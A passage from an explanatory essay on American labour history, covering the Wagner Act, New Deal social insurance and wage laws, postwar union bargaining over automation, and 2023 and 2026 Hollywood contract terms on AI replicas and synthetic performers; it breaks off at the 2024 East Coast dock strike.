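General Motors refused to negotiate while strikers held its property, and it argued that they were a minority. Virginia Tech's *General Motors Statement, January 21, 1937* gives the company's claim that 110,262 of the 139,312 employees at 43 affected plants had protested against the strikes. The company was probably right that few workers took part in the occupation, but its figures are poor evidence of what workers wanted, since it had pressed them to sign its petitions. In secret ballots in 1940, a clear majority of General Motors workers who voted chose the CIO's union, although by then they had seen what it could win.

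The sit-down was also illegal. A judge ordered the strikers out, but Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, refused to use the National Guard to evict them. Murphy was a Democrat who had just won office with labour support. On 11 February 1937 General Motors agreed to recognise the union as the representative of its own members. The next month U.S. Steel, the largest steel company, recognised a CIO union without a strike. Neither agreement used the Wagner Act's election procedure.

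On 12 April 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four. Jones & Laughlin, a steel company, had dismissed ten union men and argued that manufacturing was a local activity, outside Congress's power to regulate trade between states. The majority replied that a strike at such a large firm would disrupt that trade. Roosevelt had proposed adding justices to the court two months earlier, and the sit-downs had just shown how much production one strike could stop. Either may have influenced the result, but nobody has established that it did.

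The labour board's caseload then rose by 1,000%. Violent resistance continued after the ruling. On 30 May 1937 Chicago police killed ten people at a demonstration outside a Republic Steel plant, and the strike there failed. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could dismiss sit-down strikers, which made the tactic much riskier.

### The wartime labour board

Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, used opinion polls to estimate the share of households with a union member. The share was between 11% and 15% from 1937 to 1940, then roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945. The early polls oversampled better-off people, which Farber and colleagues correct for as far as they can. On these figures, the war raised union membership more than the first years of the Wagner Act did, although it built on unions and legal rights that already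 existed.

After the United States entered the war in December 1941, union leaders promised not to strike. In return, the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes, adopted a policy called maintenance of membership. A worker in a unionised plant typically had 15 days to leave the union. Anyone who stayed had to keep paying dues until the contract expired. War factories were hiring millions of people, so unions gained members without winning over each one. The board also pressed companies with defence contracts to accept unions.

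In return for this security, unions agreed not to strike, giving up their main source of bargaining power. The war board also limited wage increases, so unions could do less to raise their new members' basic pay. Many workers struck anyway, often against their own leaders' orders.

### Black workers and the unions

Many AFL unions and independent railway unions excluded Black workers, in their constitutions or through local practice. Civil rights organisations asked Congress to add a clause denying the Wagner Act's protection to unions that discriminated. The AFL opposed the clause, and the Act passed without it. Exclusive representation made this discrimination more damaging, because a union that refused to admit Black workers could still be the only body allowed to bargain for them.

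A similar railway law had the same flaw. The white firemen's union on southern railways used its position as exclusive representative to negotiate Black firemen out of their jobs. Bester Steele, one of those firemen, sued. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that a union must fairly represent everyone in its bargaining unit, but it did not require the union to let Black workers join.

The CIO recruited workers of all races, partly on principle and partly because employers had broken strikes by hiring Black workers, whom unions shut out. White members often resisted. In June 1943 about 25,000 of them walked out of the Packard plant in Detroit after the company promoted three Black workers. Even so, Farber and colleagues find that when unions were at their largest, from the 1940s to the 1960s, union households were more likely than others to be non-white. The new industrial unions thus brought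 many Black workers into collective bargaining but did not treat them equally.

### Why did Congress pass the Act?

The political scientist Michael Goldfield attributes the passage of the National Labor Relations Act to the strikes of 1933 and 1934 and the radicals who helped lead them. The Act's preamble fits this view, since it presents bargaining as a way to prevent strikes that disrupt trade. The sit-down strikes came too late to explain the vote in Congress, but they helped make the law effective.

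Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold, also political scientists, give more weight to elections and officials. An earlier Wagner bill stalled in the spring of 1934, and Congress passed a weaker resolution instead. That November the Democrats gained seats in both houses, which is unusual for a president's party in a midterm election, and the stronger bill passed the next year. But the San Francisco and textile strikes also took place between the two bills, so the timing alone doesn't show how much strikes or votes mattered. Both probably contributed, since the strikes put the issue before Congress and the election supplied a large majority.

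Wagner and his staff played a larger part than the president in winning the Act, and they had their own reasons for wanting it. They thought the Depression had lasted partly because workers earned too little to buy what industry could produce, and the Act attributes low "purchasing power" to unequal bargaining power. Wagner had also chaired the first board under the recovery act and seen employers defy it. That experience explains much of what the Act contains, including its majority rule and enforcement powers.

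In *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, White emphasises the interests of capitalism and of some employers. Coal and clothing firms had undercut each other for years, and a union could limit the damage by imposing the same wages on all of them. White also names business figures who favoured a larger role for unions, including Walter Teagle of Standard Oil of New Jersey. But Standard Oil was known for company-run representation plans, which the Act outlawed, and the labour board's first chairman recalled that employers "almost universally did not welcome the Act". Sympathetic employers may have influenced the ideas behind the law, but they can't explain why it passed when most businesses opposed it.

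White's larger criticism comes from the left. In his account, the Act gave workers better pay and protection from persecution in exchange for leaving control of production, including the choice of machines, to management. He thinks this bargain eventually ruined the unions, and it did narrow what most of them fought for. But the radical unions he prefers were close to collapse by the mid-1920s, so it is hard to show that their methods would have won more.

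### Was the New Deal an exception?

Cowie (2016) calls the years from 1935 to 1973 a "long exception" in *Reframing the New Deal*, because American courts and governments had usually opposed unions. The Depression helped make the exception possible, as did the near halt to immigration from southern and eastern Europe after 1924, which eased hostility between native-born and immigrant workers. Religious conflict also subsided. Roosevelt's Democrats could hold together northern workers, Black voters in the North and white southern segregationists, as long as the party did not challenge segregation.

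Cowie adds that the opening for major reform lasted less than three years. By 1938 the New Deal was in retreat, and he argues that the war rescued both the unions and the Democratic Party. He considers these circumstances unlikely to recur, so he thinks advocates for workers would do better to experiment with local laws and new kinds of worker organisation than to wait for another Wagner Act.

Cowie argues persuasively that many things had to go right at once. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because it rests on a single case and he chose the conditions after seeing the result. Some of the conditions were not enough by themselves. Congress restricted immigration in 1924, and unions kept shrinking for the rest of the decade. A similar survey of American history in 1932 would have given little reason to expect the Wagner Act of 1935.

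## What did New Deal social insurance, wage rules and taxes do?

The Wagner Act helped workers who could form a union, and in the same years Congress passed other laws that could reach workers without one. The Social Security Act of 1935 created pensions, unemployment insurance and aid for poor families, and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage. Income tax also changed, first for the very rich and then, during the Second World War, for most people with a job.

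### Old-age insurance

The best-known part of the Social Security Act is the federal old-age pension. From January 1937 workers paid 1% of their wages and employers matched this, with both rates due to rise in steps to 3% by 1949. The tax applied only to the first $3,000 a year from each employer, so someone earning $6,000 paid a smaller share of their wages than someone earning $3,000. The pension received no money from general taxation. Roosevelt had sent the plan back to his officials to make it more clearly self-supporting.

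The pension formula favoured low earners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Major Changes in the Social Security Cash Benefits Program* notes. For most workers, the rules in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Act of 1935* (1935) come to this:

monthly pension = $15 + (W − $3,000) / 1,200

W is the total a worker had earned in covered jobs since the start of 1937, and the formula applies to totals between $3,000 and $45,000. Someone who earned $600 a year for 20 years would get $22.50 a month from the age of 65. Someone who earned $1,800 a year for the same period would have paid three times as much tax but would get $42.50 a month, less than twice the pension. The scheme therefore redistributed income mainly among workers, and took little from owners of capital except through the employer's half of the tax. Economists generally think workers bear much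 of that half too, through lower wages.

Monthly pensions were originally due to start in 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the date up to 1940 and, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, added benefits for survivors and dependants.

### Unemployment insurance and the tax credit

States had debated unemployment insurance since 1916, but by the end of 1934 only Wisconsin had passed a law. VCU Libraries' *Early History of Unemployment Insurance* attributes the delay to fear of putting local employers at a disadvantage. A state that taxed its employers to pay for benefits might lose business to a neighbour that didn't.

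The Social Security Act removed this disadvantage by taxing employers in every state. Firms with eight or more workers owed the federal government 1% of their payroll in 1936, 2% in 1937 and 3% from 1938, but they could subtract what they paid into an approved state unemployment fund, up to 90% of the federal tax. In 1938, a firm with a $100,000 payroll in a state with no scheme would owe the federal government $3,000, and its workers would get no unemployment benefit in return. In a state with a scheme, the same firm could pay $2,700 into the state fund and $300 to the federal government. A state could therefore no longer save its employers money by having no scheme. Every state had an unemployment insurance law by July 1937 (Rosbrow, 1985, *Unemployment insurance system marks its 50th anniversary*).

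Most states paid unemployed workers half their full-time weekly wage, up to $15 a week, for 13 to 16 weeks. Approved state laws also had to let unemployed people turn down certain jobs without losing benefits, including jobs that were vacant because of a strike, jobs on substantially worse terms than was usual locally, and jobs that required them to leave a union. The scheme improved workers' outside option and also protected their bargaining power, because officials could not threaten to cut off benefits to make unemployed people replace strikers.

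The states disagreed about who was to blame for unemployment. Wisconsin gave each employer a separate account and charged more to those whose workers drew more benefits, to encourage steady employment. A commission in Ohio proposed a single fund with equal rates, because it thought much unemployment was beyond any one employer's control. The federal law allowed both, but it also gave firms credit for contributions that a state had waived because few of their workers had drawn benefits. This made Wisconsin's approach attractive, and variable rates became standard. They discourage layoffs a little, but they also give employers a reason to contest their former workers' claims.

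### Aid to poor families

The Act also gave states money for people too poor to wait for insurance. For state pensions for needy old people, the federal government paid half of the first $30 a month per person. For aid to dependent children, it paid a third of the first $18 a month for the first child and a third of the first $12 for each other child in the home. States ran these programmes and decided how much to pay.

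A child qualified only if a parent had died, left home or become unable to work. A family with two healthy parents at home got nothing from this programme, even if the father had lost his job to a machine.

### The Fair Labor Standards Act

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage for women. It upheld a similar law from Washington state in March 1937, and two months later Roosevelt sent Congress a national bill. As Grossman recounts in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, the bill proposed a minimum of 40 cents an hour and a 40-hour week. Members of Congress offered 72 amendments, almost all of which would have weakened it.

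The Fair Labor Standards Act, which Roosevelt signed in June 1938, set an initial minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a standard week of 44 hours, or $11 for a full week. In October 1939 the minimum rose to 30 cents and the standard week fell to 42 hours, and the week fell again to 40 hours in October 1940 (Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act*). Employers could demand longer hours if they paid one and a half times the normal rate for them. The Act also set a general minimum working age of 16 in the industries it covered, which employed only about a fifth of the labour force.

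Some southern employers told the Labor Department that they would have to dismiss everyone if they had to pay 25 cents. Northern members of Congress had reason to support the bill because factories in their states competed with southern ones that paid much less. The leaders of the clothing unions wanted a strong law, while the heads of the AFL and the CIO wanted to limit it to low-paid workers without unions. Many union leaders feared that employers would pay no more than the legal minimum, and that wage boards would take over matters the unions preferred to negotiate.

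Congress did not link the minimum wage to prices or to other wages, so inflation could later erode its value without a vote to repeal it.

### Income tax

Congress raised the top rate of federal income tax from 25% to 63% in 1932, under Hoover, mainly to reduce the deficit. Roosevelt's 1935 tax law raised it to 79%, but only on income above $5 million a year, and John D. Rockefeller was reputedly the only person who paid it. By 1944 it was 94%, on income above $200,000. It stayed above 80% until 1964, when Congress began a series of cuts that went much further in the 1980s.

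Few people paid close to these rates on their whole income, because the rates applied only to the top slice and the tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) was about 25% for most of the period. The high rates may still have held down pay before tax. An executive who would keep 9 cents of an extra dollar had little reason to press for a larger salary, though wartime pay controls and strong unions also held down top salaries.

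Most Americans paid no income tax before the war. About 4 million people paid it in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945. Congress lowered the income at which the tax began, and from 1943 employers deducted it from each pay packet. These changes were meant to pay for the war and restrain inflation, and ordinary workers paid much of the cost. The wartime system also gave later governments a large and reliable source of money.

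### Who was left out?

Old-age insurance covered about half of American jobs. It excluded farm workers, domestic servants, government employees, the self-employed and charity staff. Farm and domestic workers also had no unemployment insurance, no rights under the Wagner Act and, in almost all cases, no minimum wage.

The exclusion of farm and domestic workers affected about 65% of Black workers and 27% of white workers, according to census figures in DeWitt (2010), *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*. These figures are approximate because the census grouped domestic work with other personal services. Charles Houston, a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), called the law a "sieve" through which most Black workers would fall (SAMHSA's *Charles H. Houston and the New Deal Exclusion*).

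DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, argues that old-age insurance excluded farm and domestic workers because officials thought the tax would be too hard to collect. Many historians instead blame southern Democrats in Congress, who wanted to keep Black workers dependent on low-paid farm and domestic work. The experts who designed the pension recommended the exclusions because farms and households were scattered and kept few records. Frances Perkins, the labour secretary, and Harry Hopkins, who ran federal relief, got the exclusions removed. But Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, surprised Perkins by asking a House committee to restore them, because his tax collectors doubted they could enforce the law. The committee agreed almost without dissent, and only 4 of its 18 members were southerners.

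Critics of this account reply that Britain already collected contributions through stamps that employers stuck in a worker's book. American officials had studied that system and thought it complicated and open to fraud. Even Houston conceded that collecting the tax from these workers would cost almost as much as it raised, though he concluded that the country needed a single welfare benefit for everyone. Britain, which had none of the South's racial politics, also left farm workers out of its unemployment insurance.

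DeWitt makes a good case about how the pension exclusions began. He is less convincing when he suggests that many of the excluded workers didn't want coverage, since he has no direct evidence from farm workers and his evidence about servants comes from after 1950. Southern members of Congress's silence is also weak evidence about their motives, because Morgenthau had already asked for the exclusions they might have wanted.

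His explanation does not extend to the other laws, because the government could let farm workers join a union or set their minimum wage without collecting a payroll tax from farms. Race also clearly influenced the aid programmes. Roosevelt's bill would have required state old-age aid to provide "a reasonable subsistence compatible with decency and health". Some southern senators feared that Washington would use such powers to interfere with how their states treated Black people, and Congress removed the requirement. Most farm and domestic workers gained old-age insurance in 1950 and 1954 but waited much longer for a minimum wage.

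### The minimum wage extension of 1966

In 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to farms, hotels, restaurants, laundries, schools, hospitals and nursing homes, starting at $1 an hour in February 1967. These sectors employed about a fifth of all workers and nearly a third of Black workers. Congress added private household servants in 1974.

In *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, Derenoncourt and Montialoux (2021) compared earnings in these industries with earnings in industries that the 1938 law already covered. Earnings in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change. In 1967 average earnings in the newly covered industries rose 5.3% relative to the others, and the gain lasted through the late 1970s. About 16% of workers there had been earning below or near the new minimum, and their pay rose by 34% on average. The overall effect on earnings was nearly twice as large for Black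 workers as for white workers.

Across the economy, Black workers earned about 41% less than white workers in 1966 and about 24% less in 1979. Derenoncourt and Montialoux estimate that the extension explains more than a fifth of the fall in the gap between 1965 and 1980. Better schooling and laws against discrimination also helped, but they took effect gradually, while almost half the narrowing came in 1967 and 1968.

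The gain in Black workers' wages is better established than the absence of job losses. Derenoncourt and Montialoux find almost no effect on employment when they compare states that had no minimum wage of their own, where extending the federal minimum to new industries mattered more, with states that did. Their estimates allow for a loss of at most 2.4% of Black workers' jobs for each 10% rise in average wages. But Bailey, Juster and Stuart (2020), in *The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage*, find modest job losses overall and significantly larger ones among African Americans. The two results are not direct opposites, because Bailey, Juster and Stuart study the whole 1966 law, which also raised the minimum in industries that already had one.

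### Did the New Deal prolong the Depression?

Output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below it in 1939. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) attribute about 60% of the shortfall during the recovery to policies that raised wages and limited competition, mainly the Wagner Act and the National Industrial Recovery Act. The Recovery Act let firms fix prices only if they also raised wages.

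In Cole and Ohanian's model, firms in about a third of the economy can act as a cartel, but only if they reach a deal with their workers. A cartel keeps prices high, and the firm's existing workers take part of the gain as higher wages and limit how many others it hires. Cole and Ohanian find that most of the harm comes from combining cartels with worker bargaining power. With a quarter of industries in cartels, output falls by only about 3% if workers have no bargaining power, but by about 14% if they have a lot. Workers outside the cartels lose because there are fewer good jobs and more competition for the rest. In the version fitted to the 1930s, cartel wages in 1939 are 20% above their normal level and other wages are 16% below normal.

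Their clearest evidence comes from coal. Soft-coal producers and miners agreed on a code under the recovery act, and real wages in that industry rose 45% relative to trend between 1932 and 1939. Hard-coal producers and miners failed to agree on one, and wages there fell 6%. But hard coal was also losing customers to oil and gas heating, which would have held wages down anyway.

For 1939 alone, the model produces a shortfall of 13%, about half the real one. The headline figure also depends on several assumptions. Cole and Ohanian assume that New Deal policy caused all of the excess in manufacturing pay, so they set workers' bargaining power at a level that puts cartel wages 20% above normal. Yet their own figures show manufacturing wages already 5% to 6% above trend in 1931 and 1932, before Roosevelt took office. The model also treats 1934 to 1939 as one period of strong bargaining, although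 the recovery act ended in May 1935 and many employers ignored the Wagner Act until 1937. Cole and Ohanian reply that collusion continued, and cite 257 occasions in 1935–36 when steel firms submitted identical bids to the Interior Department.

In a reply written after the 2008 financial crisis, the Levy Economics Institute denies that either law prolonged the Depression. It argues that public spending and jobs programmes had a much larger effect, and a positive one, but were too small to employ everyone who wanted work. Their small size could explain why unemployment stayed high, but it doesn't show that cartels and higher wages did no harm.

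The economist Gauti Eggertsson made a more direct challenge in 2012. He argued that interest rates were already near zero in 1933, and people who expected prices to fall had good reason to postpone spending. Policies that raised wages and prices could make them expect inflation instead, which would lower the real cost of borrowing and encourage them to spend. The same policies would reduce output in normal times, so both sides agree that cartels are usually harmful. They disagree about whether the conditions of 1933 reversed the effect.

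Cole and Ohanian's later study of 18 countries, *The Impact of Cartelization, Money, and Productivity Shocks*, finds that cartel policies account for most of the Depression in countries that adopted them, including Germany and Italy. But it treats these policies as a kind of tax on labour and infers their size from the model, so the estimated effect could include other obstacles to hiring.

The case against the recovery act is fairly strong, at least for its price-fixing, which even Roosevelt came to regret. The case against the Wagner Act is weaker because the Act had little force before 1937. This evidence has little bearing on social insurance or the minimum wage, which Cole and Ohanian did not study.

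### Machines or the slump?

Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines replacing people faster than new work appears. Many Americans in the 1930s thought it explained much of the Depression, and in January 1940 Roosevelt told Congress that the country had to find jobs faster than invention took them away.

Shorter hours were the New Deal's most direct answer to unemployment. Supporters of the Fair Labor Standards Act said it would create jobs for millions of unemployed people. If 100 people work 48 hours a week, the same work at 40 hours each needs 120 people. This assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but employers who have to pay more per hour may hire fewer people or buy more machines. *Behavior of the Labor Market* (2012) cites Powell's argument that high wages under the recovery act sped up the replacement of workers.

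Unemployment insurance was better suited to a slump than to permanent job losses. Thirteen to sixteen weeks of benefits could support someone until a factory reopened, but not someone whose whole trade had disappeared. Roosevelt argued for it in 1934 as a way to keep up spending and slow the downward spiral of a crisis. But it came late, because states could not pay benefits until two years after they began collecting contributions, and it did nothing for people already out of work in 1935. Pension taxes also took money out of a depressed economy for three years before monthly pensions began.

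The Second World War gave the clearest evidence that machines were not the main cause of mass unemployment. Government orders and military service brought unemployment down to between 1% and 2% by 1944. It was only about 4% in 1948, even though most soldiers had come home and American factories were more productive than in 1929.

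## What have unions won when machines threatened jobs?

Around 1950 the leaders of America's industrial unions expected employers to automate and did not try to stop them. The CIO told its members that it had no record of trying to "halt technical developments", as Hertel-Fernandez (2026) recounts in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*. It wanted a say in how employers introduced machines, a share of the gains for workers, and support for people who lost their jobs. Hertel-Fernandez credits this approach with a generation of widely shared growth. But in their settlements, unions won money far more often than a say over machines, and the workers who lost their jobs often got the least.

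### The General Motors formula

The United Auto Workers (UAW) at first tried to bargain over car prices as well as wages. Its members struck against General Motors for 113 days in 1945–46, demanding a 30% raise with no increase in car prices. They also asked the company to open its books if it claimed it couldn't afford both. General Motors refused to bargain over prices, and the strikers settled for a raise of 18.5 cents an hour.

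In May 1950 the two sides signed a five-year contract covering 275,000 workers, which the magazine Fortune called the "Treaty of Detroit". Chrysler had just come through a 100-day strike over pensions, so General Motors had good reason to pay for five years of peace. The contract included pensions and part of the cost of medical insurance, and it raised wages by a formula that the company had first accepted in 1948:

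yearly raise in cents per hour = (rise in the consumer price index ÷ 1.14) + 4

The first term protected workers against inflation. With the index near 170 in 1950, a worker earning about $1.50 an hour got raises in proportion to prices. The 4 cents, called the annual improvement factor, was the workers' share of rising productivity.

Suppose prices rise by 8%, close to what happened in the year after the Korean War began. The index goes up by 13.6 points, which is worth 12 cents. The improvement factor brings the total raise to 16 cents, so a worker on $1.50 can buy about 2.5% more. Because everyone gets the same 16 cents, a skilled worker on $2.00 has no real gain, while someone on $1.20 gains nearly 5%. The formula narrowed pay gaps inside the company, and skilled workers resented it. In 1953 the union got them an extra raise, according to the heritage organisation MotorCities. In 1955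 the improvement factor became 6 cents or 2.5%, whichever was higher, as the Detroit Free Press reported, so anyone earning over $2.40 got the percentage.

The inflation money was also less secure than basic pay, because it would shrink if prices fell. By 1952 it came to 26 cents an hour, and TIME's *Wages & Salaries* reported that the union wanted 21 cents of it made permanent. General Motors didn't have to reopen the contract until 1955, but it gave way on this and other points in 1953.

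A raise equal to inflation plus productivity growth keeps the labour share constant, because the wage bill and the value of output then grow at the same rate. But the improvement factor was a rough figure for the whole economy and did not depend on how fast General Motors was automating. If output per hour there rose by 4% a year while real pay rose by 2.5%, the company could decide without the union whether to keep the difference or pass it on to car buyers.

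In exchange, the union accepted limits on what it could bargain over. Lawyers, Guns & Money describes the contract as the end of the union's attempt to gain more control over production, and *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* says that the 1948 and 1950 agreements confined bargaining to wages and benefits. *UAW's Contract Victory at GM Marks a Turning Point* (Jason, 1950), published in a socialist newspaper, welcomed the contract but called its five-year term dangerous.

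The loss of control mattered most to workers whose jobs disappeared. The historian Thomas Sugrue estimates that Detroit lost about 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, as companies automated and built new plants elsewhere. A contract that left investment to management could do little to stop either. Black workers suffered most, since they had less seniority and other employers often refused to hire them.

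### Pay for laid-off car workers

In 1955 Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, demanded a guaranteed annual wage. Ford and then General Motors agreed to a smaller benefit, supplementary unemployment pay. Each company put 5 cents per hour worked into a fund, which topped up state unemployment benefit to 65% of a laid-off worker's take-home pay for four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. A worker who normally took home $80 a week and received $30 from the state would get $22 a week from the fund for the first four weeks and $18 after that. The fund paid each worker at most $25 a week.

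Later contracts were more generous. By 1961 the formula was 62% of gross pay plus an allowance for dependants, which UAW Solidarity, the union's newspaper, put at about three-quarters of an average worker's take-home pay. The scheme suited an industry that regularly laid people off and called them back, but it did less for workers whose jobs had gone for good, because the payments eventually stopped. New workers also needed a year's seniority to qualify. In 1975 General Motors and Chrysler laid off so many people that the payments exhausted their funds.

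### A levy on each ton and each record

The coal miners' union went further than most in welcoming machines. Its president, John L. Lewis, had long argued that the industry had too many mines and miners, and that high wages would push operators to mechanise. The 1950 agreement with the main soft-coal companies raised daily pay by 70 cents to $14.75, and raised the companies' payment into the union's Welfare and Retirement Fund, begun in 1946, from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal. The payment rose to 40 cents in 1952. The fund paid pensions of $100 a month, bought medical care for miners and their families, and built ten hospitals in Appalachia, where many mining towns had barely had a doctor.

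Because operators paid into the fund by the ton, replacing a miner with a machine did not reduce what they owed. A levy on hours or wages would have shrunk as machines replaced miners, giving operators another reason to install them. Between 1950 and 1960, employment in soft-coal mines fell from about 416,000 to 169,000, while output per miner roughly doubled, from about 1,240 to 2,450 tons a year. If every mine had paid, the fund's annual income would have risen from about $155 million to $166 million over the same period.

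But output also fell, by about a fifth, as railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas. Many small mines didn't pay the levy, and the fund had to support more and more retired miners. It withdrew medical cards from miners who had been out of work for long, cut the pension to $75 in 1961 and gave up its hospitals soon afterwards. The miners who lost their jobs to machines were among the first to lose the benefits that mechanization had helped to fund. Black miners, who more often loaded coal by hand, lost their jobs faster than white miners. The trustees also weakened the fund by leaving large sums without interest in a bank that the union owned, as a federal court found in 1971.

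Musicians had already tried a levy on the product, in their case records. Sound films had put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930, and by 1940 radio stations and jukeboxes were using records in place of live bands. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, complained that his members were putting themselves out of work by making records. From 1 August 1942 he banned them from recording.

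At first, record companies sold what they had in stock and recorded singers, who didn't belong to the union, with choirs instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia, which had larger back catalogues, held out until November 1944. Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban during the war, but Petrillo refused. The companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and 5 cents per record, depending on its price, into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts.

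The fund gave work to musicians whom records had displaced, including those who had never made one. But Congress restricted employers' payments to union-run funds in 1947, and after a second recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over. Recording musicians came to resent the fund because in the 1950s Petrillo sent it money that they thought belonged to them, and in 1958 many in Los Angeles left to form a rival union. Neither recording ban brought back the jobs lost in cinemas and radio stations.

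### Buying out the rules on the docks

West Coast dockers had won strict working rules after a bloody strike in 1934. The rules limited the weight of each sling of cargo, set the size of gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same goods twice. By the late 1950s employers were using more machinery anyway, and Harry Bridges, the president of the dockers' union, concluded it was better to sell the rules than to lose them one by one.

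The agreement of October 1960 let employers drop most of these rules and bring in new equipment. In return they put $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. The fund paid a docker with 25 years' service $7,920 on retirement, or monthly payments if he left early. Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered docker because of machines, and to make up weekly pay if there was too little work. That guarantee was never needed, as trade grew quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War. In 1966 the fully registered men shared out the $13 million set aside for it.

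The employers gained even more, saving several times what they had paid, by the economist Paul Hartman's estimate. The main losers were men on the "B" list, who did much of the hardest work but had no claim on the fund, and people who might have become dockers later. Containers, which the agreement hardly anticipated, then eliminated far more work than the old rules had preserved. In 1971 the union struck for more than four months, partly over who would pack the containers.

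East Coast dockers chose a levy, under which shipping companies have paid $1 per ton since 1960 on containers that union members did not pack. The companies added similar payments in 1971 and 1977. According to USMX's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the dockers' union and the port employers' alliance, the money supplements wages and pays for health care. Unlike the General Motors formula, the levy does not rise with inflation. Each of the three payments is still $1 per ton, though consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since 1960.

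### Washington's response

These settlements helped only workers who had a union. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining and gave trainees an allowance similar to unemployment benefit. Congress mainly wanted to help experienced workers who had lost their jobs to machines. As unemployment among these workers fell, officials turned the programme towards young people and the long-term poor.

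The economist Orley Ashenfelter later compared people who trained in 1964 with similar workers who didn't. Men earned about $150 to $500 a year more just after training, but half of that gain disappeared within five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gain lasted. These were useful sums when many trainees earned less than $3,000 a year, but they wouldn't replace the wage a miner or car worker had lost. Because trainees chose to enrol, some of the difference may reflect their motivation rather than the training.

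In 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther and the head of IBM, as well as the economist Robert Solow. Its report of February 1966 found that productivity had grown faster since the war, by about 3% a year instead of 2%, but not fast enough to explain high unemployment. The commission blamed weak demand and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It still thought some people would need help, and recommended a minimum income for every family and 500,000 public jobs for people who could not find other work.

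By the time the report appeared, a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War had helped push unemployment below 4%. The fall supported the commission's diagnosis but removed the pressure to act on its advice, and Congress adopted neither proposal.

### Writers and actors

The first large disputes over generative AI were in Hollywood. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Both wanted higher pay from streaming as well as limits on AI.

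The writers' contract lets studios use AI but takes away much of the saving. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated script, but it must disclose that AI wrote it and must credit and pay the writer as the first author, not at the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to (WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These rules don't guarantee a number of jobs. Separate rules on the minimum size of writing teams do more to protect jobs, and the guild kept them in 2026 although studios wanted to loosen them.

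The guild also wanted payment when studios let AI companies train on its members' scripts, but it didn't win a guaranteed payment like the fixed amount per record that musicians won in 1944. The new four-year agreement (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause doesn't require notice from a studio that trains a system for its own use. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) calls the result more limited than it might appear.

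The writers used much of their leverage on health care. Studios agreed to put an estimated $280 million more into the guild's health fund, which fewer working writers were paying into and whose costs were rising rapidly.

Actors face two uses of AI. A digital replica copies a real actor's voice or appearance. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that doesn't resemble anyone recognisable, such as Tilly Norwood. The terms below come from SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, which covers the 2023 contract, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

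| Use | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning an actor to make a replica | Allowed with consent and normally 48 hours' notice | The studio must also have a business reason, but need not volunteer it |
| Using a replica the actor already owns | Allowed with consent, at any price the two sides agree | Minimum of an actor's daily rate, plus repeat fees where an actor would get them |
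| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | Allowed without consent | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor agreed before the strike | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Using a synthetic performer | Allowed after notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |
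| Licensing performances to train AI | No rule | Notice and talks, as for writers |

Requiring consent gives actors only limited protection, because a studio can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges this, and adds that studios already made scanning a condition of some jobs but were less open about it. A well-known actor can refuse and still expect to work, but a background actor with plenty of competitors may lose the job.

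The union had planned to demand that studios using synthetic performers pay into a fund what human actors would have cost, a proposal known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax". Studios rejected it. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides instead agreed on the "significant additional value" test, but did not define it. A studio has to show that the synthetic performer adds something that neither an actor nor a replica of one could. If the union disagrees, it can ask a neutral arbitrator for a binding decision and seek more than an actor's pay in damages.

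Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. This could work while synthetic performers are a novelty. Once they are common, a few arbitration rulings will settle what the phrase means, so studios will know in advance what they can get away with.

Members approved the contract with 91.4% of the vote on a turnout of 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The contract runs until June 2030, and four years is a long time to wait to renegotiate terms on a technology changing this fast. Jason's complaint about the car workers' five-year contract applies here too.

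### The East Coast docks

In October 2024 striking dockers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract that followed raises top pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour (Fortune, 2025). It also has the most detailed automation clause of any of these agreements.

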